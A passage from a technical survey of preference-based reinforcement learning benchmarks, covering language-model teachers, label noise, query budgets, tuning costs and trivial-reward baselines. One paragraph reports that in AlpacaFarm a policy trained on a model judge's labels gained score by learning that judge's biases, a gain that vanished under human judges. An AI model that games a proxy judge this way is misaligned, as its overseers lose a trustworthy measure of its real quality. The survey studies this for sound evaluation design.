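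Ten copies of GPT-4o each write a scoring function, and the program combines their scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence. For each function, it divides the two segments' scores by their sum to get shares a and b. It leaves a belief of 0.3 × (1 − |a − b|) undecided and splits the rest between the segments in proportion to a and b. It then multiplies the beliefs from all the functions, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what remains.

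Suppose two functions each assign shares of 0.55 to segment A and 0.45 to segment B, and a third assigns 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. A majority vote would pick A, but the combined belief is 0.30 for A and 0.68 for B, so the rule picks B. This rule did better than majority voting in tests on Walker and Button Press. Performance improved as the number of functions rose from one to three to ten, but hardly changed at twenty.

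A weakness of the rule is that the shares depend on where each function's scale starts. Scores of 10 and 5 give shares of 0.67 and 0.33. If another function adds 100 to both scores, the shares become 0.51 and 0.49, and that function has almost no influence. With the setting of 0.3, the undecided belief can also never be the largest, so the teacher almost never reports a tie.

With PEBBLE as the learner and five runs per task, PrefCLM did about as well as a simulated teacher on most of six tasks. It did better than the simulated teacher on Button Press and Door Unlock, but not on the walking and running tasks. A second version kept only the functions that agreed well enough with 15 preferences from a human expert. This helped most on the hardest tasks, Quadruped and Drawer Open.

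### What newer methods ask for

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed the kind of answer the model gives. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks for a rating of each observation instead of a comparison, and reports that this uses the model's feedback more effectively. In RL-VLM-F, by contrast, comparisons beat raw scores between 0 and 1 on every task. On Open Drawer, the vision-language model probably gave nearly every image a 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Whether ratings work may therefore depend on how a method collects and learns from them.

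*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) asks the language model to rank a list of outcomes. It fits the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining outcome. If three outcomes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. A ranking of five outcomes gives the order of ten pairs, so one query to this teacher is not equivalent to one query in B-Pref.

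*VLM-AR3L* (2026) still compares pairs of single images, on the grounds that models reason less reliably about several images or video in complex scenes.

Other methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adopts RL-VLM-F's labelling scheme and describes mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels than cross-entropy. If the reward model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the label is wrong, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.99, while the slope of the absolute error is about 0.01. With absolute error, a wrong label on an obvious pair therefore changes the model very little. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) labels pairs by how closely each image matches the task description, and sends a limited share of the doubtful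 pairs to a more reliable teacher.

### When 46% wrong labels are good enough

Li, Kethireddy and Das tested how much a model's errors matter in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, alongside the artificial noise functions described earlier. Their teachers were three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The prompts closely followed RL-VLM-F. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels with uniform flips at each model's error rate:

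| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return with model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the 7B model was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, yet its agent learned to balance the pole fairly well. The agent trained with uniform flips at the same rate failed, as expected, since by the rule given earlier it needs roughly 140 times as many labels as one trained without flips. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model made its errors, which was mostly on pairs of similar images.

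An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the two pole angles are nearly equal in 90% of pairs, and the language model labels those pairs at random, with a 50% error rate. In the other 10%, one pole is clearly more upright, and 8% of the labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 8%, or 45.8%. The reward model still learns that an upright pole is better than a fallen one, because 92% of the labels on clear pairs are right. Uniform flips at the same overall rate would make 45.8% of those labels wrong.

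The other rows don't show that a model's errors are generally milder than random ones. The model's labels led to a higher return than uniform flips in only two of the six comparisons. The 32B and 72B models each had a single run per task, so chance could explain most of these differences. It could also explain why the paper's agent learned faster from the 7B model than from the larger ones on CartPole, where the 7B model led to the lowest final return.

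No agent solved Soccer with either kind of label. Some of the labelling errors on Soccer were on pairs of images that differed in an important way. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and preferred the other image, so the label penalised success. In RL-VLM-F, where the arm was invisible, Gemini-Pro's labels had matched true-reward labels on Soccer, so the images may matter as well as the model. Much stronger models have appeared since Qwen2.5-VL, so these error rates are a poor guide to a current model's.

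As with simulated noise, an error rate alone isn't enough to describe a model teacher. Researchers should also report accuracy at several levels of difference between the two segments, as Wang and colleagues did for RL-VLM-F, and the share of pairs on which the model gave no preference. A model that gives no preference on any of the hard pairs can have a very low error rate on the rest.

### A simulation checked against people

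The best evidence that model teachers can rank methods correctly comes from work on language models rather than robotics. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for methods that train a language model on comparisons between two responses to an instruction. They then trained and judged the same methods with crowdworkers.

The simulator has 13 annotators: five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They differ in their prompts and the examples in them, and two have instructions to prefer long or short responses. To imitate people's inconsistency, the simulator also replaces half of the training labels with coin tosses. This flips 25% of all training labels and halves the cost.

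Each system's score was its win rate, the share of test instructions on which annotators preferred its response to Davinci003's. The simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation, another measure of rank agreement, of 0.98. But the rankings included models such as GPT-4 that Dubois and colleagues did not train, for which only the judges differed. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94. In the published scores, the two rankings disagree on the order of one of the 15 pairs among the six remaining systems, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.87.

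Two of those six systems learned only from example responses, so the comparison of preference-learning methods includes only four. Those four kept the same order in the human test, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The experiment left two more methods out of the human test because they had done badly in development, so it couldn't show whether the simulator had underrated them.

The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt agreed about as often, but it was a worse substitute for human labels in training. With human labels, training too hard against the reward model eventually lowered the win rate. The full simulator reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 annotator did not, and it wrongly ranked a method that picks the best of 1,024 responses above PPO. The simulator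 reproduced the decline mostly because it flipped 25% of its labels. Dubois and colleagues chose that rate because it was the lowest they tested that produced the decline, so the match is partly built in.

Uniform flips are also a crude model of human inconsistency. Crowdworkers marked about 18% of their preferences as only slight, and they probably contradict themselves more on such pairs than on obvious ones. AlpacaFarm's rankings may therefore not hold for methods that filter out wrong labels. Dubois and colleagues also note that they used only simple instructions with a single reply, one 7-billion-parameter starting model and a small group of crowdworkers. Good settings didn't carry over from simulated to human labels either. The penalty that keeps PPO close to its starting model was ten times as strong with human labels.

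### Making a model teacher repeatable

A benchmark needs a teacher that gives every research group the same labels for the same queries. The company that runs a hosted model can change or withdraw it, so a paper should name the exact version, not just "GPT-4V". Downloadable weights, such as Qwen2.5-VL's, avoid this problem. Saved labels also avoid it in offline experiments with fixed pairs, but an online agent produces new pairs that need new labels. Researchers who use PrefCLM's approach can publish the scoring functions, which will label any new pair in the same way at almost no cost.

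The benchmark should also specify the full prompt, including the goal description and how the program renders the images. For Sweep Into, RL-VLM-F described the goal as minimising the distance between the cube and the hole, which is more specific than asking for the cube to be swept in.

The order of the two options needs a rule because models can favour one position. AlpacaFarm's annotators tended to prefer the first response, so Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order. Suppose a model picks the first image 70% of the time when it can't tell two apart. With random order, this only adds noise. If the program always put the older image first, the older behaviour would win 70% of these comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score it higher. Asking about each pair in both orders shows which answers depend on position, but doubles the number of queries.

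Sampling temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator used a temperature of 0, so it gave its most probable answer each time, and repeating a query can't average out an error. AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators used a temperature of 1, so their repeated answers can differ.

Usage limits and prices can restrict how many queries an experiment uses. In RL-VLM-F, GPT-4V's usage limits held Fold Cloth to 500 queries, while the rope and water tasks had up to 12,000. A Meta-World task had up to 20,000 queries per run. With two model calls per query, five runs take up to 200,000 calls. AlpacaFarm's training labels cost $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. At those 2023 prices for text, the 80,000 queries needed to compare two methods on four tasks would cost $480 instead of $24,000. A benchmark should report the number of calls and the price, since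 a group with less money may have to run fewer queries or use a weaker model.

### Who decides that a label is wrong

Unlike SimTeacher, a language model doesn't base its answers on a true reward. Li and colleagues could report that Qwen2.5-VL was wrong 45.8% of the time on CartPole only because CartPole has a reward function. On a task without one, researchers could measure how often the model contradicts itself, but not how often it is wrong.

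Like human labels, a language model's labels can disagree with the true reward without being wrong. On Sweep Into, agents trained on Gemini-Pro's labels succeeded more often than agents trained on true-reward labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the true reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't needed to push it into the hole. On Cheetah, PrefCLM's agent ran on two legs, while the agent trained by the simulated teacher hopped on its back leg. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call the first gait more natural. The true return doesn't measure how natural a gait is, so ratings from people who don't know which teacher trained which agent would be better evidence.

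When a language model is both teacher and judge, the agent can improve its score by learning the model's biases. In AlpacaFarm, PPO trained on simulated labels had a win rate of 46.8% with simulated judges, compared with 36.7% for the model it started from. With human judges, the gain disappeared: PPO won 43% of the time and the starting model 44%. PPO trained on human labels reached 55% with human judges. Dubois and colleagues intended the simulator for comparing methods, not for training models to release, and its ranking of methods matched human judgements much better than its estimate of PPO's improvement did. A benchmark with a model teacher should therefore score the final agents by human judgements or by a true reward that the teacher never sees. It should also keep human labels for a fixed sample of queries, so that researchers can check each new version of the teacher against the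 same answers.

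## What a query budget has to count

People take time to answer queries and a hosted model's answers cost money, so researchers compete to reach a good score with as few queries as possible. But two methods with the same budget of 1,000 queries can differ widely in how much of a teacher's time they take, how much information they get from each answer, and how much they rely on resources the budget doesn't count.

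### The budgets in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues divided each budget into sessions. During a session, the program stops training the agent and puts a batch of queries to the teacher. PEBBLE's settings were:

| Tasks | Budget | Queries per session | Sessions | Agent's steps between sessions | Steps per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 500 | 50 | 10 | 20,000 or 30,000 | 50 |
| DMControl | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20,000 or 30,000 | 50 |
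| DMControl | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 20,000 or 30,000 | 50 |
| Meta-World | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Meta-World | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 5,000 | 25 |

On DMControl, Walker uses the shorter interval and Quadruped the longer one. A larger budget adds queries to each session but doesn't add sessions, so the teacher sees the agent's new behaviour no more often with 2,000 queries than with 500.

The largest Meta-World budget has ten times as many queries as the largest DMControl budget but only five times as much footage, because its segments are half as long. Its 20,000 queries each show the teacher two 25-step segments, which adds up to a million steps of footage, about as many steps as the agent takes over the 200 sessions. A human teacher would also have to be available 200 times during a single run.

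### Budgets differ between papers

SURF and RUNE both extend PEBBLE and aim to reduce the number of queries it needs. The *RIME* experiments include both methods, with different budgets from those in SURF's original tests:

| Task | PEBBLE in B-Pref | SURF in its original tests | RIME, SURF and RUNE in the RIME tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 to 2,000 | 100 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Cheetah | not tested | up to 1,000 | 500 or 1,000 |
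| Quadruped | 500 to 2,000 | up to 1,000 | 2,000 or 4,000 |
| Hammer | not tested | 10,000 | 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000 |

B-Pref and RIME have matching budgets only on Button Press and Sweep Into, at 10,000 or 20,000 queries on both tasks. On Walker, SURF had five to ten times as many queries in the RIME tests as in its own. The B-Pref paper lists its DMControl budgets for the two tasks together, so the table gives the same range for both. To find the budget for a particular experiment, readers have to look in the code that Lee and colleagues published, where the scripts are sorted by task, teacher and budget.

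Newer papers make query budgets even harder to compare by changing the tasks. *SENIOR* reports a result with 250 labels on a door-locking task that neither B-Pref nor RIME includes, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether 250 is few or many by the standards of those two papers.

Even on the same task, comparing query budgets from different papers doesn't reliably show how many queries a method saves. On Window Open, a Meta-World task, SURF used 400 queries to match an agent trained on the true reward. This is usually compared with the 2,500 queries PEBBLE used in its own paper, which suggests a sixfold saving. PEBBLE succeeded with 2,500 but might have needed fewer. It fell far short with 400, so its requirement lies somewhere between the two, and the saving could be much less than sixfold.

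An advantage can also disappear when the conditions change. In the *RIME* experiments, SURF and RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks when results were averaged over flip rates of 10% to 30%. On Walker, PEBBLE's average return was 692, RUNE's 584 and SURF's 211. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to save queries rely too heavily on the quality of the answers. The larger budgets may also have contributed, since SURF's benefit on Walker was greatest with only 50 or 100 queries. Noise is probably the main cause, though, because some query-saving methods matched or beat PEBBLE at low flip rates and fell behind as the rate rose.

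### From queries to hours

Kim and colleagues recorded how long the human labels for Preference Transformer took. For the large maze datasets, with 1,000 queries each, they needed between one and two hours, which is 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per query. At that rate:

| Queries | Human time for one run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 to 12 minutes |
| 500 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 20,000 | 20 to 40 hours |
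| 80,000 | 80 to 160 hours |

Labeling a DMControl budget takes at most an afternoon, while the largest Meta-World budget in B-Pref takes up to a full working week. RIME's largest Hammer budget would take two to four weeks, and ten runs would take ten times as long.

These figures are rough, because the same footnote gives very different rates for other datasets. Kim and colleagues needed one to two hours to answer 100 queries on some of the Hopper and Walker data, or 36 to 72 seconds per query. On other datasets they answered 500 queries in at most ten minutes, or at most 1.2 seconds per query, although every clip lasted three seconds. Either they often decided before a clip had finished, or the footnote contains a mistake. The maze figure of 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per query is the most plausible of the three, since people can watch two three-second clips side by side and choose in that time.

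Clip length also affects the conversion. Kim and colleagues' clips had 100 steps. Played at the same speed, a 50-step DMControl segment would last 1.5 seconds and a 25-step Meta-World segment 0.75 seconds. Short clips take less time to watch, but a person may have to replay them to see any difference. Longer clips also improved learning in the *LEMUR* experiments, so a paper that reports 500 queries without the clip length omits information needed to estimate both the labeling time and how much the labels help learning.

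The best solution is to measure labelling time directly by having a small group of people label a sample of the benchmark's own queries. Readers could then use the median time per query for each task to convert every query budget into labelling time.

### How much a label can tell the learner

A preference between two segments has two possible values, so an error-free label carries at most one bit of information. If a program flips labels at random with probability ε, the limit falls to

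information = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

A binary preference label carries at most 0.53 bits of information when 10% of labels are randomly flipped, 0.28 bits at 20%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. A thousand labels from B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which flips 10% of them, can therefore carry no more information than 531 correct labels.

A label reaches this limit only when the learner considers both segments equally likely to be better. Suppose the reward model accurately estimates a 90% chance that segment A is better. A label that is always correct then carries 0.47 bits on average, and one with a 10% chance of being flipped carries 0.21. The noise removes more than half of the information, compared with a little under half when the learner considers both segments equally likely to be better.

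*RIME* offers a rough check of whether this limit predicts anything about trained agents, because Cheng and colleagues varied the flip rate and the budget separately. In the table below, N is 500 queries on Walker, 2,000 on Quadruped and 10,000 on Button Press. The information limit is the budget multiplied by the bits per label, and the rows are in order of that limit:

| Flip rate | Budget | Information limit | Walker return | Quadruped return | Button Press success |
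|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2N | 0.56N | 894 | 477 | 93% |
| 10% | N | 0.53N | 909 | 484 | 100% |
| 20% | N | 0.28N | 806 | 400 | 92% |
| 30% | 2N | 0.24N | 741 | 301 | 80% |
| 30% | N | 0.12N | 493 | 117 | 39% |

The first two rows have nearly the same limit and nearly the same returns on the two walking tasks. Below them, performance falls with the limit on all three tasks. Each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations as large as 184 on Quadruped, so the close agreement is partly luck. The earlier estimate that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)² also puts the five conditions in the same order, so the table can't show which formula is better. Still, both formulas predict that doubling the budget roughly makes up for raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20%, as it did for RIME.

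Cheng and colleagues' practice of raising the budget with the flip rate looks more reasonable when the budget is measured in information. On Hammer, 20,000 labels with 10% flipped can carry at most about 10,600 bits, and 80,000 with 30% flipped can carry at most about 9,500. Their main results for Hammer therefore keep information nearly constant, while the number of queries and the teacher's time vary. A paper could reasonably hold either information or queries and teacher time constant, provided it states which.

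Letting a teacher also answer "equal" raises the limit to 1.58 bits per query, reached when all three answers are equally likely. This gives B-Pref's Equal teacher an advantage over its Oracle teacher for the same number of queries.

### Which pairs to ask about

Asking better questions is the most direct way to get more from a budget. Lee and colleagues compared several selection rules for PEBBLE on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 and ten runs each:

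- Uniform selection picks pairs at random from the stored experience.
- Disagreement selection draws a larger random batch and keeps the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models vary most.
- Entropy selection keeps the pairs for which a single reward model's prediction is closest to 50%.
- Coverage selection ignores the predictions and spreads the chosen pairs out, so that no candidate in the batch is far from a chosen one.
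- Two hybrid rules first filter by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage to the pairs that remain.

Disagreement and entropy rules can favour different pairs. Suppose three reward models put the probability that segment A is preferred at 90%, 50% and 10% in one pair, and all put it at 50% in another. The disagreement rule picks the first pair. The second pair gets the highest possible entropy score, even if the models have correctly learned that its two segments are equally good. An entropy rule can therefore keep querying real ties, while a disagreement rule stops once the models agree.

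On Quadruped, both uncertainty rules did better than the others. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the Equal teacher called a tie when the budget was 2,000. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules and still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues expect the reward model to learn more from uncertain pairs, even when the answer is a tie. That is plausible, because if one model predicts a 90% chance that A is preferred and another predicts 10%, a tie label corrects both.

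The result may not hold for a teacher who has to choose a winner, because the answer on those pairs would depend on a tiny difference in reward. The query count may also understate the time a human teacher spends, since people probably take longer to compare two clips that look equally good. If an uncertain pair takes 7 seconds and a random one takes 4, then 1,000 uncertain queries take as long as 1,750 random ones. Selecting uncertain pairs would then save time only if random selection needed more than 1,750 queries to do as well.

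One task is also a narrow basis for a general rule, and uncertainty selection had not helped PEBBLE on Walker or Cheetah. A more basic problem is that most selection rules aim to improve the reward model as a whole, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't necessarily improve the agent. For instance, the model may be least certain about clips from early in training, in which the robot thrashes on the floor. More labels on those clips would make the model more accurate on behaviour the agent has already abandoned. A benchmark that scored selection rules by the accuracy of the reward model could therefore favour the wrong one.

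### When to ask

Lee and colleagues also tested whether it matters how queries are spread over training. PEBBLE normally uses the same number of queries in every session. They compared this uniform schedule with a decaying one, in which the number falls roughly in proportion to T/(t + T), and an increasing one, in which it grows roughly as (T + t)/T. The current step is t, and T is, according to the paper, the episode length. The total stayed the same, and the first session was twice the uniform size under the decaying schedule and half under the increasing one. With a budget of 1,000 queries over ten sessions, the first session has 200 queries under the decaying schedule, 100 under the uniform one and 50 under the increasing one.

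Averaged over ten runs, neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks. This supports using the uniform schedule by default, but the test used only the error-free teacher, and the first session's share of the budget varied only between 5% and 20%. Asking all the queries at the start, which made Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents perform worse, is a much more extreme schedule.

The paper's formula for the decaying schedule would have given a more extreme test than the one it reports. With T = 1,000, the number of steps in a DMControl episode, and Walker's sessions 20,000 steps apart, the formula would put at least a third of all queries in the first session, instead of a fifth. Lee and colleagues must have used a larger T or some other scaling, so researchers who want to repeat the experiment should copy the session sizes rather than use the formula.

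### Costs outside the query count

A skipped query takes up the teacher's time but gives the learner no label. In the algorithm Lee and colleagues published with B-Pref, each session has a fixed number of queries, whatever the answers, so skips use up the budget. If a Skip teacher discards 30% of queries, a budget of 1,000 yields 700 labels. Another paper might count only labels, so the teacher would have to view about 1,430 pairs to supply 1,000. Both papers could report a budget of 1,000. Counting queries is better, since a person has to watch both clips before deciding to skip them. It also makes the Quadruped result more striking, because the Skip teacher was more useful than Oracle there even though it must have given fewer labels. A paper should report both the number of queries asked and the number of labels received.

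Experience in the environment is easy to collect in simulation but not on a real robot. PEBBLE's ten sessions on Walker span about 200,000 steps, and its 200 sessions on Meta-World span about a million. At 20 steps per second, a real robot arm would need 14 hours for a million steps, not counting time to reset the scene or repair the arm. The exploration phase before the first query takes additional time.

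Some methods, such as RUNE, reduce the number of queries by using more or different experience. If three reward models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one step and 0.5 each for another, the averages match, but RUNE's exploration bonus is larger for the first step because its predictions vary. The agent tries out behaviour whose reward is uncertain, which later queries can cover. This requires no extra answers from the teacher, but if RUNE needs fewer queries and more steps than PEBBLE to reach the same return, a comparison by queries alone will show only the reduction in queries. Plots of return against steps, with a separate curve for each query budget, show both differences.

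There is no sensible way to convert demonstrations into a number of queries. TREND's expert demonstrations show the agent what to do at every step, which comparisons don't do directly, and they require someone who can perform the task. The fair approach is to give the competing methods the same demonstrations, as Huang and colleagues did.

#### Labels that a method makes for itself

In each session, SURF draws ten unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer for every labelled one and uses the reward model to predict the preferred segment in each. It trains on a prediction as a label only when the model's confidence is above 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% confidence corresponds to a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, between the predicted total rewards of the two segments.

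SURF also takes a random shorter piece of each clip in a pair, with both pieces the same length, and keeps the original label on the assumption that the preference would usually be the same. This gives the model many slightly different examples per answer. On Walker with 100 queries, each addition alone improved on PEBBLE, and the two together worked best.

Neither technique takes any of the teacher's time, so it is right to leave both out of the budget. But "100 queries" no longer describes all the training data, which can include up to 1,000 more pairs that the model labelled itself. These labels contain no new information about the teacher's preferences, and they can spread the model's errors when the teacher is noisy.

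*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* builds a ranked list of trajectories from the teacher's answers, then generates extra preference pairs from the list. Sorting 100 segments by inserting each one into the list with a binary search takes at most 573 comparisons, and the finished list implies the order of all 4,950 pairs. Unlike SURF's labels, the labels for these extra pairs follow logically from the teacher's answers if those answers are consistent.

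When a teacher's answers are used to sort segments into a ranked list, one wrong answer can produce many wrong labels. Suppose 99 segments are already in order and the teacher gives a wrong answer in the first comparison for the last segment. That segment ends up in the wrong half of the list, and dozens of pairs may be wrong as a result. With independently chosen pairs, the same mistake would spoil one label. A comparison of listwise and pairwise methods should therefore hold the number of teacher answers constant and include at least one noisy teacher.

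### Tuning as hidden feedback

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the number of queries per session. Lee and colleagues tuned all settings of each algorithm separately for each task. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, they chose the interval between sessions from four values and the number of queries per session from five, which makes 20 combinations.

In an online experiment, each combination needs its own training run, and each run produces new behaviour that needs new labels. With one run of 10,000 queries per combination, the search would take 200,000 queries, or 200 to 400 hours of human labelling, for a single task. The reported budget would still be 10,000, and it's easy to overlook the other 190,000 queries when a simulated teacher answers them instead of a person.

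Offline methods can reuse the same labels for every combination of settings, so tuning them doesn't multiply the queries. But with both offline and online methods, researchers usually pick the settings with the highest true return, and someone who is training a robot from preferences because they have no reward function can't measure that.

Choosing the best of 20 combinations of settings conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which is less than five correct labels can convey. The advantage is still not trivial, because those bits are about the finished agent's performance on the true reward, and a preference between two short clips gives very little information about that. If PrefPPO learns well with one interval and fails with another, the choice of interval can matter more than hundreds of extra labels.

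Methods differ in how much they depend on tuning. RIME uses the same filter settings on every task, except for one decay rate that differs between DMControl and Meta-World, and takes its remaining settings from PEBBLE. SURF also keeps PEBBLE's settings but uses a stricter confidence threshold on Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah than on other tasks. Both methods inherit settings that earlier researchers tuned for PEBBLE on some of the same tasks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RIME's extra settings take additional effort to tune.

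#### Three ways to limit it

A fixed allowance gives each method the same number of tuning runs per task. This stops a team from trying 200 combinations for its own method and two for the baseline. Tuning still relies on true return, and the allowance favours methods with few settings, because 20 runs cover 20 values of one setting but only four or five values for each of two settings. That bias is arguably fair, since a user would face the same difficulty.

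With shared settings, each method must use one configuration on all tasks. This is closer to what a user could do and is easy to enforce. However, a method could lose on B-Pref because no single network size suits all of the benchmark's tasks. PEBBLE's networks, for example, have 1,024 units per layer on DMControl and 256 on Meta-World. One configuration per collection of tasks would be a reasonable compromise.

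Held-out tasks separate tuning from testing. Researchers might tune on Walker and Button Press, freeze the settings and report results only on Quadruped and Sweep Into. This best matches real use, where the true reward on the new task isn't available to tune on. But two test tasks are very few, and a method might do badly just because Quadruped needs a lower learning rate than Walker, as it did for PEBBLE in B-Pref (0.0001 against 0.0005).

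Of the three, held-out tasks most directly address the information a user lacks, and they combine well with a fixed allowance on the tuning tasks. If a method needs adjusting on each new task, the teacher can choose among the trained agents by comparing their behaviour. With 20 agents, a knockout contest takes 19 comparisons. The budget should count those 19 queries and all the labels used to train the 20 agents.

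### Curves over several budgets

Which of two methods performs better can depend on the query budget. In a hypothetical example, method A reaches a normalised return of 0.80 with 200 queries and 0.85 with 2,000, while method B reaches 0.50 and 0.95 with the same budgets. A is the better choice for someone with 20 minutes of an expert's time, and B for someone with an afternoon. Testing only one of the budgets would identify the better method for only one of these users.

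B-Pref recommends comparing normalised returns at several maximum budgets. The SURF tests on Walker show why this is useful. SURF outperformed PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, but most clearly with 50 and 100. Large budgets can also hide differences entirely. In the *RIME* tests with an error-free teacher, RIME, PEBBLE and a third method, MRN, all succeeded 100% of the time on Button Press, so the result doesn't show which would have performed best with a tenth as many queries.

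Budgets that double from one to the next cover a wide range with few experiments. On the DMControl tasks, budgets of 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 would include all of B-Pref's and extend well below them. Readers could then see how many queries each method needs to reach, say, 80% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. This would replace ratios such as the one for Window Open with a direct measurement.

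Each point on such a curve needs its own runs, because the budget determines when the queries are made. Under B-Pref's schedule, the first 500 queries of a 2,000-query run all fall in the first three sessions, when the agent has barely begun to learn, while a run with a budget of 500 spreads them over all ten. The return after 500 queries in the longer run is therefore not a result for a budget of 500. Five budgets with ten runs each on four tasks take 200 runs per method. If that is too many, three budgets, each four times the last, are more informative than extra runs at a single budget.

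## Choosing tasks on which the learned reward matters

A benchmark can fail to rank methods if its tasks let an agent do well whatever reward it learns, even with the teacher, label errors and query budget controlled. On some widely used offline datasets, agents trained with a reward of zero at every step score about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

### B-Pref's four tasks

B-Pref's four tasks (Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into) give the agent numerical readings, such as joint angles and positions, instead of camera images. Their true rewards are dense, meaning they reflect the agent's progress at every step. A sparse reward for Button Press, by contrast, would stay at zero until the robot pressed the button.

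The team left out images and sparse rewards because readers couldn't tell whether a method that failed on such a task had failed because of reward learning, vision or exploration. An agent that sees only pixels must first learn to extract positions from them, and an agent with a sparse reward must reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything.

Dense rewards also make the simulated teacher workable. If only 5% of segments contain any reward, both segments total zero in about 90% of random pairs, and the Oracle teacher has no basis for a preference. B-Pref gives two conflicting rules for such ties. The formula for the error-free teacher always picks the second segment, while the SimTeacher algorithm, with Oracle's settings, picks at random. The conflict doesn't matter on dense tasks, where exact ties are rare, but on a sparse task the choice of rule would determine most of the labels.

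Lee and colleagues name images and sparse rewards as directions for future work. They also acknowledge that B-Pref doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the robot's dynamics or starting position change. A reward model might favour a posture that produces fast walking only at one body weight, and its B-Pref score wouldn't suffer, because the robot is the same in training and testing. B-Pref also has no baseline showing how well an agent does with an uninformative reward.

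### The trivial-reward test

To find out whether a task depends on the reward, researchers can train an agent with the same data and algorithm but a trivial reward in place of the true one, then score it on the true reward. The usual replacements are zero at every step, a constant such as the dataset's average reward, a random number for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. If the agent still does well, researchers can't use the task to rank reward learners, because a method that learned nothing useful would also score highly.

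In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown ran this test with zeros and the average reward on D4RL, a popular collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. They tried four offline algorithms (AWR, BCQ, BEAR and CQL) and published the scores for AWR, or advantage-weighted regression, on 17 datasets with three runs each. Six of the 17 are:

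| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained agent | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |

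On data from a partly trained HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the agent with zero reward reached 95% of the score it got with the true reward. On Hopper, the agent scored higher with the constant reward than with the true reward on four of the five datasets. But in the mazes, the agent with trivial rewards scored close to or below a random policy. The maze data shows a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying those movements doesn't take it to the one goal that is scored.

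Shin, Dragan and Brown conclude that random and multi-task data are best for testing reward learners, and that an agent with only expert data doesn't need a learned reward. Their evidence on expert data is weaker than it looks, because even with the true reward, AWR scored only 468 on expert HalfCheetah data, about a ninth of its score on data from the partly trained agent. It evidently failed to learn from the expert data under any reward, so its similar scores across rewards don't show that the reward was unnecessary. Comparing rewards on a dataset is informative only if the true reward produces a competent agent.

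### Why an agent can do well without a reward

AWR trains the policy to repeat recorded actions, and it gives more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. The weight of an action is

exp((R − V) / τ)

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return the algorithm expects from that state, and τ is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. The agent then simply imitates the recordings, which researchers call behavioural cloning. If the recorded robot runs well, so does its imitator.

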